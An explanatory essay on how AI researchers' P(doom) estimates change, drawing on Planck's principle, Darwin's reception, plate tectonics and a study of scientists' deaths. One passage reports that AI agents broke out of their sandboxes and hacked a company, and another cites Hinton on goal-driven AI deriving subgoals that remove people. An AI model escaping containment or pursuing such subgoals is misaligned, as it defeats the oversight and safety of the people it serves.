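# How and why senior researchers change their minds about AI risk

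## What counts as a change in expert opinion, and what could cause one

Leading AI researchers disagree about whether the technology they built could destroy humanity, and since 2023 several of them have publicly changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the neural network technology behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio have warned of catastrophe since 2023. Hinton told the Guardian in autumn 2026 that there is a 10% to 20% chance that AI drives humanity extinct in the coming decades, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). CBS News quoted Bengio in a November 2026 headline, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. But LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather'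 Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on expert opinion, because any change in the evidence in 2023 applied to all three of them.

### Existential risk and P(doom)

Existential risk from AI is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. The Black Death was catastrophic in this sense. Extinction would be existential, and so would a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. People might cause such an outcome on purpose, with AI-designed weapons, or AI systems might escape human control. In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how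 humanity could end*, Hinton says that a system working towards a goal somebody gave it may derive subgoals that lead it to get rid of people.

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability of such a catastrophe. Published figures cover nearly the whole range. Grey and Segerie list LeCun at under 0.01% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Some of that spread is real disagreement, but some arises because people are estimating the probability of different events.

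In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes both estimates. Either number could be called Christiano's P(doom), depending on what counts as doom.

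Estimates differ just as much in the time span they cover. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). When an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind in 2023 about the chance of personally dying from AI, rather than of everyone dying, Krakovna said about 20% by 2100. Hubinger's smaller number may well imply the higher risk, because a steady 10% per decade would add up to more than half by 2100.

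Estimates also differ in what they assume. Christiano's two figures assume that powerful AI already exists, while Hubinger's is unconditional. In September 2026 Christiano wrote of expecting a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without better methods of alignment, meaning methods for making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Somebody could agree with that and still have a low P(doom) because they expect that nobody will build superintelligence soon, or that the methods will improve in time.

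In 2024 Hinton gave two estimates, a personal one above 50% and one of 10% to 20% that allowed for the opinions of others. Grey and Segerie, who list the lower figure, and Growiec and Prettner (2025), who list about 50% in *The Economics of p(doom)*, both report his opinion fairly.

None of these numbers comes from a calculation that others could check. Hinton has said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). A move from 10% to 15% is therefore weak evidence of a change of opinion. A person can also become more alarmed without changing their number, if they expect the danger sooner. Hinton spoke of a roughly 10% chance of catastrophe in 2023, and on the BBC programme Newsnight in September 2026 he again called 10% a not unreasonable estimate. But the period in which he expected the danger had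 shrunk from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, and then to perhaps ten or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026).

### Changed minds, changed groups and changed candour

Conversion here means a change of view within one person. Composition change means that a group's average opinion shifts because people join, leave or answer for the first time, without anyone changing their mind. Both can produce the same headline. Suppose 80 of a field's 100 researchers put the risk at 5% and the other 20 put it at 30%, for an average of 10%. If 100 newcomers arrive who all say 30%, the average doubles to 20% and the typical answer rises from 5% to 30%, although the original researchers' views haven't changed.

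Sometimes the only thing that changes is what people will say in public. Hinton said he left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the risks of AI, so the date of a first public warning shows at most that the change of mind had happened by then. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose measured words for the press while voicing fear in private. This is one person's testimony, but if it is accurate, a wave of alarmed statements could occur because speaking out had become easier, without any change in belief. Public statements could also exaggerate private concern. Some people read Hubinger's public support for Coxon as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, though Axios rejects that interpretation, arguing that influential figures had said similar things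 for years.

### Four explanations

Most scientists would like to think that evidence and argument change their minds. A researcher might read a new result, or think through why advanced AI could be hard to control, and become more or less worried. In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism about a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because of his own latest research. In a survey by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This also seems to support the idea that evidence and argument change minds, but a survey taken once cannot show whether the arguments persuade people who encounter them or whether people who are already worried seek out the safety literature.

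A capability demonstration is a public result showing that an AI system can do something people did not know it could do. The release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 is the standard example. This kind of trigger has a specific date and reaches people who have never read a paper on AI safety.

Social influence is a change of stated or real opinion caused by what colleagues, employers, friends or the press say, without new evidence on the question. Its purest form is an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later agreement adds no information. Social and personal pressures can also keep an opinion from changing. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes how painful it is for researchers to consider that their life's work may be destructive, and how readily they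 turn to reassuring arguments instead. A researcher whose opinion did not change in 2023 may have weighed the evidence and found it unconvincing, or may have had a great deal to lose by changing it.

The best-known statement of composition change is Planck's principle. The physicist Max Planck wrote in his *Scientific Autobiography* that a new scientific truth "does not triumph by convincing its opponents" but because they eventually die and a generation grows up that is used to it. Nintil, a blog on science and its institutions, compares this remark with Lavoisier's earlier hopes for young chemists and Darwin's confidence in "young and rising naturalists". The philosopher Thomas Kuhn popularised the remark by quoting it in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that proof alone cannot move scientists from one paradigm, a field's shared framework of theory and method,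 to another, because rival paradigms differ partly over what counts as a good answer. On this view, an old scientist who resists a new paradigm for life breaks no rule of science. But Kuhn expected that most scientists could be won over one way or another. Tests of the principle on the reception of evolution and plate tectonics have given it little support. It also fits badly with 2023, when opinions shifted within months and Hinton, the oldest of the three laureates, was 75.

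Each explanation leads to different expectations about who moves, when, and in what order.

| Explanation | Who moves | When | In what order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and argument | People who have studied the question, towards more concern or less | After a relevant finding, or whenever they first meet an argument | Specialists in AI safety before the rest of the field |
| Capability demonstrations | People whose expectations the result broke; those who saw it coming stay put | Within weeks or months of the result | People with early access to the system, then many unconnected people at once |
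| Social influence | Colleagues, students and employees of those who have already moved | After a prominent statement or a change of job, with or without a new result | Prominent people, then their contacts |
| Composition change | Nobody | When the membership of the group, or the choice of whom to ask, changes | Newcomers differ from the start; established members keep their views |

In practice, the explanations are hard to separate. ChatGPT was a capability demonstration, but it was also what everybody's colleagues were talking about that winter, so the timing of a cluster of changes of opinion in early 2023 fits both explanations. To distinguish them, it helps to know whether people with few ties to the worried researchers also changed their minds, and whether anyone did so when there had been no new demonstration.

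### How far should evidence move someone?

Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging real changes of mind. Someone who thinks a claim is 5% likely gives it odds of 1 to 19. If they then observe something four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, the rule is to multiply the odds by four, which is called the likelihood ratio. The new odds are 4 to 19, which is 4 chances in 23, or about 17%.

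Someone who starts at 0.1% and makes the same observation ends at about 0.4%. Both people have reasoned correctly and agree on how strong the evidence is, but the one who started higher has gone from a background worry to roughly Hinton's published range, while the other's estimate is still too low to be newsworthy. A person who doesn't become worried has not necessarily ignored any evidence.

People can also disagree about the likelihood ratio itself. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hinton saw this as science fiction coming true. In LeCun's view, the agents did what they had been asked to do, and the sandboxes were leaky and badly designed. If bad engineering would have produced the incident whether or not future AI threatens humanity, the likelihood ratio is close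 to 1, and someone who gave that threat a 5% probability before the incident should still give it about 5% afterward.

### Arrival and danger

It helps to split the risk into two probabilities. "Arrival" is the probability that very capable AI will arrive by a given date, and "danger" is the probability that catastrophe follows if it does. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker systems, the overall risk is arrival multiplied by danger.

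Suppose someone sees a 20% chance that such AI arrives within 20 years and a 25% chance that it would be dangerous if it did. Their estimate of the overall risk is 5%. An impressive new model then appears, and they raise the chance of arrival to 70%. Their overall estimate rises to 17.5%, almost the same jump as in the Bayesian example, though their opinion about how dangerous such AI would be has not changed. A sceptic who makes the same revision but puts the chance of danger at 0.1% goes from 0.02% to 0.07%, a change too small to notice.

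This matters because a capability demonstration is direct evidence about when AI will arrive, but only indirect evidence about whether it will be dangerous. A program that solves a famous mathematical problem shows that machines can do mathematics at that level, but not what goals a more capable machine would pursue or whether its makers could switch it off. It can still affect estimates of danger indirectly, because earlier arrival leaves less time for safety research, and because seeing what kind of system is on the way may make control look harder or easier. An escape from a sandbox is different because it is direct evidence about control. But on the whole, a demonstration should alarm people who had already accepted the argument about danger but thought the danger was far off. Bengio reports roughly this experience, having read the argument about control years before ChatGPT and GPT-4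 cut the expected wait for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years.

Bengio has reasoned explicitly in this form. In July 2023 he based a 20% figure partly on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI or its users would turn it against humanity at scale. (Those two alone multiply to more than 25%, so some other factor must have lowered the total.) The economists Growiec and Prettner divide P(doom) further, into four component probabilities, and call estimating them "daunting". The danger itself also has several parts, and *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* includes the objection that a single P(doom) figure doesn't separate them. One person's number may be high because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another's because they think it could but won't.

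### Four kinds of record

Nobody can observe a change of mind directly, and each of the available records has a blind spot.

Public statements are dated and often include reasons, but they show only what a person was willing to say and when. People usually give their reasons later, looking back on why they changed their minds. The statements also come overwhelmingly from famous people, who may not be typical.

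Citations in scientific papers offer some evidence of expert opinion. Scientists don't write them for opinion researchers, and they go back much further than any survey. But a citation is not an endorsement, since scientists also cite work to attack it or because a reviewer insisted. A scientist who has quietly changed their mind may cite nothing that shows it.

Surveys reach researchers whom journalists never interview. Those on AI often include a question about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, and separate questions about catastrophe. HLMI means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Most of these surveys are repeated cross-sections, in which the organisers put the same questions to a fresh sample each time. The results show how a group's answers move but not which individuals changed theirs, so they can't distinguish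 researchers changing their minds from a change in who belongs to the group. Non-response bias is another problem, because the people who answer may hold different opinions from those who don't.

A panel surveys the same people more than once, so it can show conversion, meaning that individuals have changed their minds. Some panels on AI risk pair specialists with superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts who usually have no special knowledge of the subject. However, panels tend to be small and their members unusual. People who agree to spend weeks answering questions about AI risk, and to return for another round, may not change their minds in the same way as their busier colleagues.

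## Evolution and plate tectonics: whether older scientists changed their minds later

Planck's principle holds that new ideas gain acceptance mainly because their opponents die. If so, most established scientists should reject a new theory for the rest of their lives, and the theory should take roughly a working lifetime to gain acceptance. Historians and sociologists can check this against scientists' dated writings. Two well-studied cases are Darwin's theory of evolution and plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of large, slowly moving plates that carry the continents.

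A theory's rapid acceptance can by itself be evidence against the principle. If a scientific career lasts 40 years and a field stays the same size, one scientist in 40 leaves each year, so turnover replaces about an eighth of the field in five years and a quarter in ten. If most of the field comes to accept a theory within a decade, some of the scientists who were already there must have changed their minds.

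### Darwin's first ten years

Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in November 1859. In *Planck's Principle* (1978), David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond asked how quickly British scientists accepted the evolution of species between 1859 and 1869, and whether younger scientists accepted it sooner. They tracked what each scientist wrote on the subject, so the sample could include only people who had put an opinion in writing, and anyone who accepted evolution early but kept quiet at first would look like a late convert.

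Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, puts the study's sample at 78 scientists, while Nintil puts it at 67, of whom 50 had accepted evolution after ten years. In Nintil's figures, those 50 averaged 39.6 years old and the 17 who remained unconvinced averaged 48.1. The sociologist Peter Messeri, summarising the same study, puts the age gap at almost ten years.

This seems to support Planck only weakly. Age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance (a correlation of about 0.3 at most), and among people who converted by 1869, it had almost no bearing on how soon they did.

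Seventeen holdouts are also too few to measure the age gap precisely. If ages in both groups had a standard deviation of about 12 years, the gap Hull and his co-authors found would be compatible with a true difference of anywhere between roughly 2 and 15 years.

So age made little difference among the majority who accepted evolution, but the holdouts tended to be older. This may be why Planck's principle is appealing. Anyone looking for the remaining opponents of evolution in 1870 would have found them older than average, and could easily have concluded that old scientists don't change their minds, although many had just done so. The same thing happened in North America. The historian Ronald Numbers writes that about twenty years after the *Origin*, believers in special creation could name only two working naturalists there on their side. One was about 60 and the other was in his seventies.

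It is harder to tell how closely these conversions followed the evidence. Most of the evidence was in Darwin's book from the start, and the next few years added some more. *Archaeopteryx*, a fossil bird with a reptile's long bony tail, was found in Bavaria in 1861. In 1862 Henry Walter Bates used natural selection to explain why some harmless Amazonian butterflies look like foul-tasting ones. But in the same year the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, published an estimate of the Earth's age that many people thought too short for evolution by natural selection. None of these was a decisive test. British scientists seem to have spent the decade thinking through Darwin's argument and discussing it with each other, so we can't tell from the record how much the argument itself persuaded them and how much they followed their colleagues' example.

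They also accepted only part of what Darwin proposed. According to the historian Edward Larson, "Darwinism" could mean either natural selection or the broader idea that species descend, with modification, from other species. By 1868 the broader idea was well on its way to displacing special creation among scientists, but natural selection remained in dispute for decades. A study that counted only believers in natural selection as converts would have found far fewer by 1869. This suggests that scientists were weighing the evidence rather than simply following a fashion, since they accepted the better supported claim and held back on the other.

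### How the evidence for moving continents arrived

The evidence from geology has much clearer dates. The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single mass and since drifted apart. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a review of how historians and philosophers have explained the episode, lists Wegener's evidence: matching coastlines and rock sequences on either side of the South Atlantic, fossil plants and animals common to Africa and South America, and traces of ancient ice sheets in India and Brazil.

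Wegener's opponents could explain some of the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. They also had a strong objection to his theory: it required the continents to plough through the ocean floor, and the forces he proposed were far too weak to push them. The physicist James Trefil points out that parts of the theory were false, including its implication that the continents rise higher on average over time. So most geologists had decent reasons to reject it, though some of the reasons given were poor. R. T. Chamberlin complained in 1928 that believing Wegener would mean having to "forget everything which has been learned in the last 70 years".

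New evidence came in the 1950s from the magnetism of rocks. As lava cools, it becomes weakly magnetized in the direction of the Earth's field, so old rocks record where the magnetic pole lay when they formed. Keith Runcorn's group in Newcastle first explained their British measurements by proposing that the pole had moved and the continents had not. If so, rocks from every continent should trace the same path for the pole. The group measured North American rocks and got a different path, but the difference disappeared if Europe and North America had once been joined, and Runcorn came to accept that the continents had moved.

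Runcorn's change of mind is one of the clearest recorded cases of a scientist being persuaded by evidence, because the result came from his own test of the rival explanation. Hardly anyone else changed their mind at the time. Most geologists did not know enough about rock magnetism to judge the result, and the specialists disagreed among themselves.

The next evidence came from the sea floor. Surveys showed that ridges run through the world's oceans for about 60,000 kilometres, and that the floor has no sediments older than the middle of the Cretaceous period. To explain this, the American geologist Harry Hess suggested in 1960 that new floor forms at the ridges and spreads outward. The continents would move with it, so they wouldn't need to plough through anything. In 1963 Fred Vine and his supervisor, Drummond Matthews, derived a prediction from this idea. The Earth's magnetic field reverses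 from time to time. If new rock forms at a ridge, records the field and then moves away on both sides, the floor should carry stripes of alternating magnetism in a pattern mirrored across the ridge.

In April 1966 Walter Pitman of the Lamont Observatory showed the American Geophysical Union a magnetic profile across the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge, known as Eltanin 19, that had exactly that symmetry. In November Lynn Sykes confirmed a separate 1965 prediction by J. Tuzo Wilson about how the faults between sections of ridge should slip. By the spring of 1967 American opinion was changing fast.

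Such a quick change could have been rational. There is no reason to expect mirrored stripes on a fixed sea floor, so finding them was strong evidence for spreading. If the profile was a hundred times as probable on a spreading floor as on a fixed one, someone who had given spreading a 5% chance should have raised it to about 84% from that result alone.

"Overnight" is too strong, though. The philosopher Michael Ruse uses almost that word in *What kind of revolution occurred in geology*, but a magazine report from 29 April 1967, reprinted in Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance*, describes a profession divided between people who found the evidence "formidable" and people who did not yet consider it proof. Trefil says the whole change took less than five years.

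The geophysicist Xavier Le Pichon, who took part in the change, writes in *The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that his colleagues adopted the theory en masse before anyone had demonstrated it, putting aside for later a few major observations that still seemed to contradict it. The geologist and historian Ursula Marvin called the rush a bandwagon. Le Pichon describes it more charitably, as a judgement that the observations that fitted the theory outweighed those that didn't. Both could be right about different people. The timing shows that strong evidence set off the mass conversion, but it doesn't show how many of the converts had examined that evidence themselves.

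### Older geologists moved first

Messeri tested the effect of age, measured by length of career, in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988). He used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists who were doing relevant research in the 1960s and early 1970s to find the year each began to work on the assumption that continents move. He also collected data on their training, research interests and career histories to check whether an apparent effect of age was really an effect of specialty or eminence.

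| Period | State of the evidence | Adopters compared with non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1963 | Rock magnetism and ocean surveys favour movement; few geologists find them convincing | 19 years older on average |
| 1964 | Vine and Matthews have made their prediction; nobody has confirmed it | 23 years older |
| From 1966 | Mirrored stripes and fault movements confirm spreading | The gap narrows, then reverses |

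The history of plate tectonics is nearly the opposite of what Planck described. When most earth scientists thought the idea of moving continents was absurd, the few who took it seriously were mostly senior scientists, such as Hess and Wilson, who were both in their fifties by the early 1960s. Younger scientists took the lead only after opinion had begun to change.

Messeri noticed that Planck's own story doesn't fit Planck's principle either. Planck was complaining about the reception of his early work on thermodynamics, which by his own rough dates took not much more than ten years to be accepted. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leader of the opposition, was only five years older than Planck, and Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped win the argument for Planck, was fourteen years older.

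### Risk and seniority

Messeri's explanation is that supporting a disreputable idea is riskier for younger scientists. A young researcher who publishes in favour of one may not get a permanent job, and has no earlier achievements for colleagues to weigh against the apparent lapse of judgement. A professor with thirty years of respected work can survive being thought eccentric on one subject. So while an idea is disreputable, senior scientists can support it more safely, even if younger scientists find it just as attractive.

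Then the idea gains ground, and adopting it becomes less risky. Adoption now depends on how much each scientist wants to make the change, and younger scientists have more reason to. They have usually published less that the new theory would undermine, and they have more years ahead in which to benefit from it. Once they no longer need protection, they move faster than their elders, and the age gap reverses. Those who still hold out are disproportionately old, as Hull and his co-authors found in Britain.

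The Chemical Revolution followed the same sequence. In a study of French chemists that Messeri cites, the first converts to Lavoisier's oxygen theory, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged, and younger chemists became more likely to adopt it only after 1785. But those first converts also had close ties to Lavoisier. Secure positions may have protected them from the risk of converting early, or they may have been friends who heard the argument early from the person best able to make it. In the second case, social influence or good access to evidence would explain their conversion.

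Darwin's case fits less well. Supporting evolution in 1860 was certainly risky. In *On the Reception of the Origin of Species* (1887), his ally Thomas Henry Huxley recalled an article in the *Quarterly Review* of July 1860 that called Darwin "flighty" and his methods "utterly dishonourable to Natural Science". If the mechanism were at work, the first British converts should have been older than the ones who followed. Hull and his co-authors found no relation between age and how early scientists converted. Perhaps the danger passed too quickly for seniority to matter much, or perhaps older scientists led at first and younger ones later, and the two effects cancelled out.

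There are also reasons to doubt the mechanism in geology. A permanent job may protect people less than it seems to, because, as Nintil objects, established professors still have to pursue work that will get their students and junior staff hired. Age is also a stand-in for more than security. A geologist with thirty years in the field might have seen more of the evidence or known more than one branch of geology, and Messeri's controls for specialty and eminence would not fully capture that. And since few people adopted the theory before 1966, the gaps of 19 and 23 years are based on a small number of careers.

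A more awkward problem is that Messeri dated acceptance by publications, and journal editors decide what gets published. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea as Vine and Matthews at about the same time, but two journals rejected it, so dating his acceptance by publication would put it too late. If editors trusted senior authors more when a claim was outlandish, older scientists would appear to have accepted the theory first even if young and old had changed their minds together. That would still be a form of Messeri's mechanism, with the risk acting through editors rather than through authors' caution, but the publication dates would then reflect when scientists could get published rather than when they changed their minds.

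Vine, a research student in 1963, is an obvious exception to the age pattern, though he published with his supervisor and worked in Britain, and the location probably mattered. According to *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, from the National Center for Science Education, Americans were the most hostile to continental drift and Europeans less so, partly because few North American geologists worked on the Southern Hemisphere, where much of the older evidence lay. Messeri's North American sample therefore comes from where supporting the idea was probably riskiest, and seniority may have been less of an advantage elsewhere.

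Helmut Weissert, a student at ETH Zürich in the late 1960s, described an example from the later phase to the European Geosciences Union. He recalled that Rudolf Trümpy, the professor of Alpine geology, found plate tectonics interesting but said it did not work for the Alps, while postdocs and lecturers were becoming convinced. We would expect this from the mechanism once an idea has become respectable, but we would also expect it if Trümpy knew the Alps very well and had noticed some of the observations that Le Pichon's colleagues were putting aside.

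### Other ideas, including a false one

Other studies have mostly found smaller effects of age, or none. Nintil cites 1995 work by Levin, covering plate tectonics and other cases, that found age made little or no difference to adoption. These results may still be consistent with Messeri's, because age gaps in opposite directions early and late can cancel out. Suppose 10 early adopters are 20 years older than the people who reject the theory at the time, and 40 later adopters are 5 years younger than the people who still reject it. Averaged over all 50 adopters, the gap is zero. To detect this pattern, a study has to divide the period by how risky the idea was.

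In the largest comparison, which covers 28 controversies between 1543 and the 1960s and nearly four thousand scientists, those younger than average were 1.6 times as likely to support the new idea. Supporters were on average 14.6 years younger than opponents. The link with age varied widely between controversies. For Freud's psychoanalysis, the correlation between age and support was −0.50, meaning that younger scientists were much more supportive. For nineteenth-century attempts to defend vitalism, the belief that living things depend on a special life force, the correlation was slightly positive. The historian Frank Sulloway argues in *Sources of Scientific Innovation* that conservative innovations such as eugenics attract different supporters from radical ones such as Darwin's. Older scientists may therefore be slower to accept some kinds of new idea but not others.

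Messeri's mechanism predicts that younger scientists will lead from the start in adopting ideas that carry little risk. Most new ideas in biomedicine are useful techniques and findings that researchers can try without risking their jobs. Packalen and Bhattacharya, in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, searched the text of nearly all biomedical papers since 1946 and found that younger researchers built on newer ideas more often. According to Nintil, the rate was about 22% for people starting out and 15% for those 40 years into their careers. The papers most likely to try a new idea had a young first author and an experienced last author. That would make sense if younger researchers are more eager to try new ideas and older ones protect them, though experienced people may also just be better at spotting which new ideas are worth trying.

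A further weakness of nearly all this research is that historians choose to study ideas that turned out to be right, such as evolution and plate tectonics. This makes everyone who adopted them early look perceptive and everyone who held out look stubborn. Polywater is an exception. In the late 1960s some chemists believed they had found a new form of water, which turned out to be ordinary water with impurities in it. Diamond found in 1988 that young scientists were no more likely than old ones to fall for it. This is only one case, but it doesn't support the suspicion that young scientists accept new ideas uncritically.

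Following a fixed group of scientists also has limits. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, divide any change in a group's average into three parts: the effect of people entering, the effect of people leaving, and changes within those who stay. They suggest that studies of Planck's principle conflict partly because researchers measure different parts.

Suppose 10 of the 100 geologists in a field accept a theory. Over ten years, 20 sceptics retire, 30 newcomers arrive who all accept it, and the evidence converts 50 of those who stay. Acceptance rises from 10% to 82%. In Sobchuk and Beheim's accounting, conversion supplies about 63% of that rise, newcomers 34% and retirements 3%. Hull and his co-authors followed scientists who were already active in 1859, so their method would have counted the conversions in this example but not the newcomers. Their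 results refute the claim that established scientists can't be won over, but don't show how much newcomers added to acceptance.

### What to expect when an idea is unpopular

If Messeri is right, the first people to defend an unpopular idea in public are likely to be senior or otherwise secure. Age itself shouldn't matter. A retired scientist or one with a private income should be as free to speak as a famous professor, while an old scientist who depends on grants from a hostile committee should be as careful as a beginner. An anonymous poll taken while the idea is still unpopular should find more young supporters than a search of publications would.

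Opinion should then appear to change faster than it does. Each respected person who speaks up makes it a little safer for the next, so one good piece of evidence can prompt statements from many people who had half-believed the idea for years. Some of the geologists who announced their conversion in 1967 may have been in this position.

Scientists with secure positions can support a bad idea as safely as a good one, so the seniority of an idea's first defenders shows mainly that they had less to lose. A junior scientist who defends an idea that early takes a bigger risk and is probably more convinced, but may still be wrong.

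## What happened to research fields after their leading scientists died

Planck's remark is about death, but the studies of evolution and plate tectonics mostly compared older scientists with younger ones while both were alive. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tracked what other researchers published in the specialties of 452 eminent life scientists before and after those scientists died. After the deaths, former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in those specialties, while researchers who had never worked with the scientists published 8.6% more.

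The study tests whether an eminent scientist's presence affects who else works on a subject, which bears on how well a field's published work reflects what its researchers think. It can't settle whether stubborn opponents have to die before a new theory is accepted, because it covered ordinary research in biomedical specialties, where there was no revolutionary theory to accept or reject.

### Deaths as a natural experiment

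When a field changes after its leader retires, it is hard to tell which caused which. The leader's exit may have let new people in, or the leader may have left after seeing that the field was running out of good questions. Studying deaths largely avoids this problem, because the date of a death seldom depends on how the research is going. Economists call this a natural experiment, because the timing is roughly as random as if an experimenter had assigned it by chance.

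Azoulay and his co-authors started from a list of 12,935 elite researchers, about 5% of the relevant workforce. Scientists qualified if they had large grants, many citations, many patents or membership of a national academy, or had won prestigious awards earlier in their careers. The 452 in the study died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or winning grants. Their deaths were "premature" only in the sense that they were still active. Their average age at death was 61, and the oldest was 91.

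The next step was to draw boundaries around the subjects each star had worked on. Boundaries based on who cites or works with whom would have been circular, since the authors wanted to measure changes in exactly those relationships. They used the tool behind the "related articles" feature of PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database, which compares titles, abstracts and subject keywords. They took each paper that a star had published as last author in the five years before death, and treated the articles related to it as one subfield. (In the life sciences, the last author is normally the head of the laboratory.)

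Ira Herskowitz, a yeast geneticist in San Francisco who died of pancreatic cancer in 2003, had 12 such papers. One of them, on how budding yeast forms spores, had 72 related articles, and 8 of those had an author who had worked with Herskowitz. The 452 stars had 3,076 of these tiny subjects in total, and a typical one contained about 60 articles when its star died.

Each comparison paper came from the same journal and year as the paper it was matched to, had similar numbers of authors and citations, and had a living elite scientist of similar age as its last author. Herskowitz's yeast paper appeared in *Science* in 1998, and one of its ten matches was a paper on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The articles related to each match formed one of 31,142 control subfields. Before the deaths, output followed much the same path in both groups.

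The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Suppose outsiders' papers fall from 100 to 80 a year in the control subfields, and from 100 to 87 in the subfields that lost a star. The second group then has about 9% more papers than if it had followed the first. The real data look roughly like this. Publishing in both groups peaked about two years before the death and then declined, but outsiders' output declined more slowly where a star had died. The reported "surge" is therefore relative to the control subfields.

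### Who came in, and what they wrote

Collaborators, meaning anyone who had ever written a paper with the star, published 20.7% less in the subfield. Non-collaborators published 8.6% more (95% confidence interval about 2.5% to 15%). The figure for collaborators changed a lot before publication. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2016), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the working paper, puts their decline at about 40% and the increase for non-collaborators at 8%.

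The non-collaborators' growth is the smaller percentage but represents more papers, because collaborators had written only about 11% of the articles. For every 100 papers in a subfield, collaborators publish about two fewer and non-collaborators nearly eight more. The net gain of about 5% could be due to chance, and it doesn't count the loss of the star's own papers. Non-collaborators wrote about 3.3 papers a year in the average subfield, so their growth amounts to roughly one extra paper every three and a half years. "It's not a revolution," Azoulay says in the American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019).

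Most of the growth came from scientists who already had careers outside the subfield and had published little or nothing in it, not from the star's competitors within it. These newcomers were not the new generation Planck described, since authors publishing their first paper of any kind accounted for only about 1% of the articles.

The newcomers wrote about the subfield's central topics, but they drew on other literature. The number of papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield increased by about 14%, while the number that cited some did not increase. The newcomers also tended to cite more recent research.

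After a star died, the number of non-collaborators' papers in the most cited 1% for their year rose by 38%, and the number in the next 4% rose by 26%. There was no clear change in the bottom three-quarters. The 38% rise was from a small base, since the average subfield contained only slightly more than one top-1% paper by a non-collaborator when its star died.

A paper can be heavily cited without overturning earlier work. In an online appendix, Azoulay and colleagues also measured disruption, meaning whether later papers cited an article without citing the work it built on. The number of highly disruptive papers did not increase. The newcomers seem to have added ideas to the subfield without displacing existing ones. They also published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would have done on other subjects.

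### How firm are the numbers?

The 185 sudden deaths are the best test of how a leading scientist's death affects a field, because a scientist with a long illness has time to arrange for a favoured colleague to take over. Non-collaborators' output rose by 2.6% after the sudden deaths, compared with 13.7% after the 229 anticipated ones.

This weakens the headline figure of 8.6%, though less than it might seem. The estimate for sudden deaths is so imprecise that it is consistent with both 8.6% and zero. The number of top-1% papers rose by a similar amount in both groups, 36% after sudden deaths and 40% after expected ones. The finding that deaths brought in more highly cited papers is therefore better supported than the finding that they brought in more papers overall.

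The size of the effect also depends on how the comparison is set up. Combining all of a star's subfields into one gave a rise of 28%. Using one control for each subfield instead of about ten gave a rise of 5%, which was no longer statistically significant. All these estimates are positive, but they vary too much to put much weight on the exact figure of 8.6%.

Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, identified a problem with one of the article's secondary estimates, which uses a function that behaves like a logarithm but can handle years with no papers. Multiplying every count by 100 should not change a percentage effect, but it raised the estimate from 0.003 to 0.017. This problem does not affect the headline figures, which come from Poisson regression, a standard method for counts that Chen and Roth recommend.

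### Did the stars keep outsiders away?

The study found very little evidence that the stars had been blocking rivals by rejecting their papers and grant applications. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that judge grant applications for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Another three had edited journals. Leaving these people out hardly changed the results. This makes organised control by the stars themselves unlikely, though they could still have blocked some rivals by writing hostile anonymous reviews, which they could do without holding any office.

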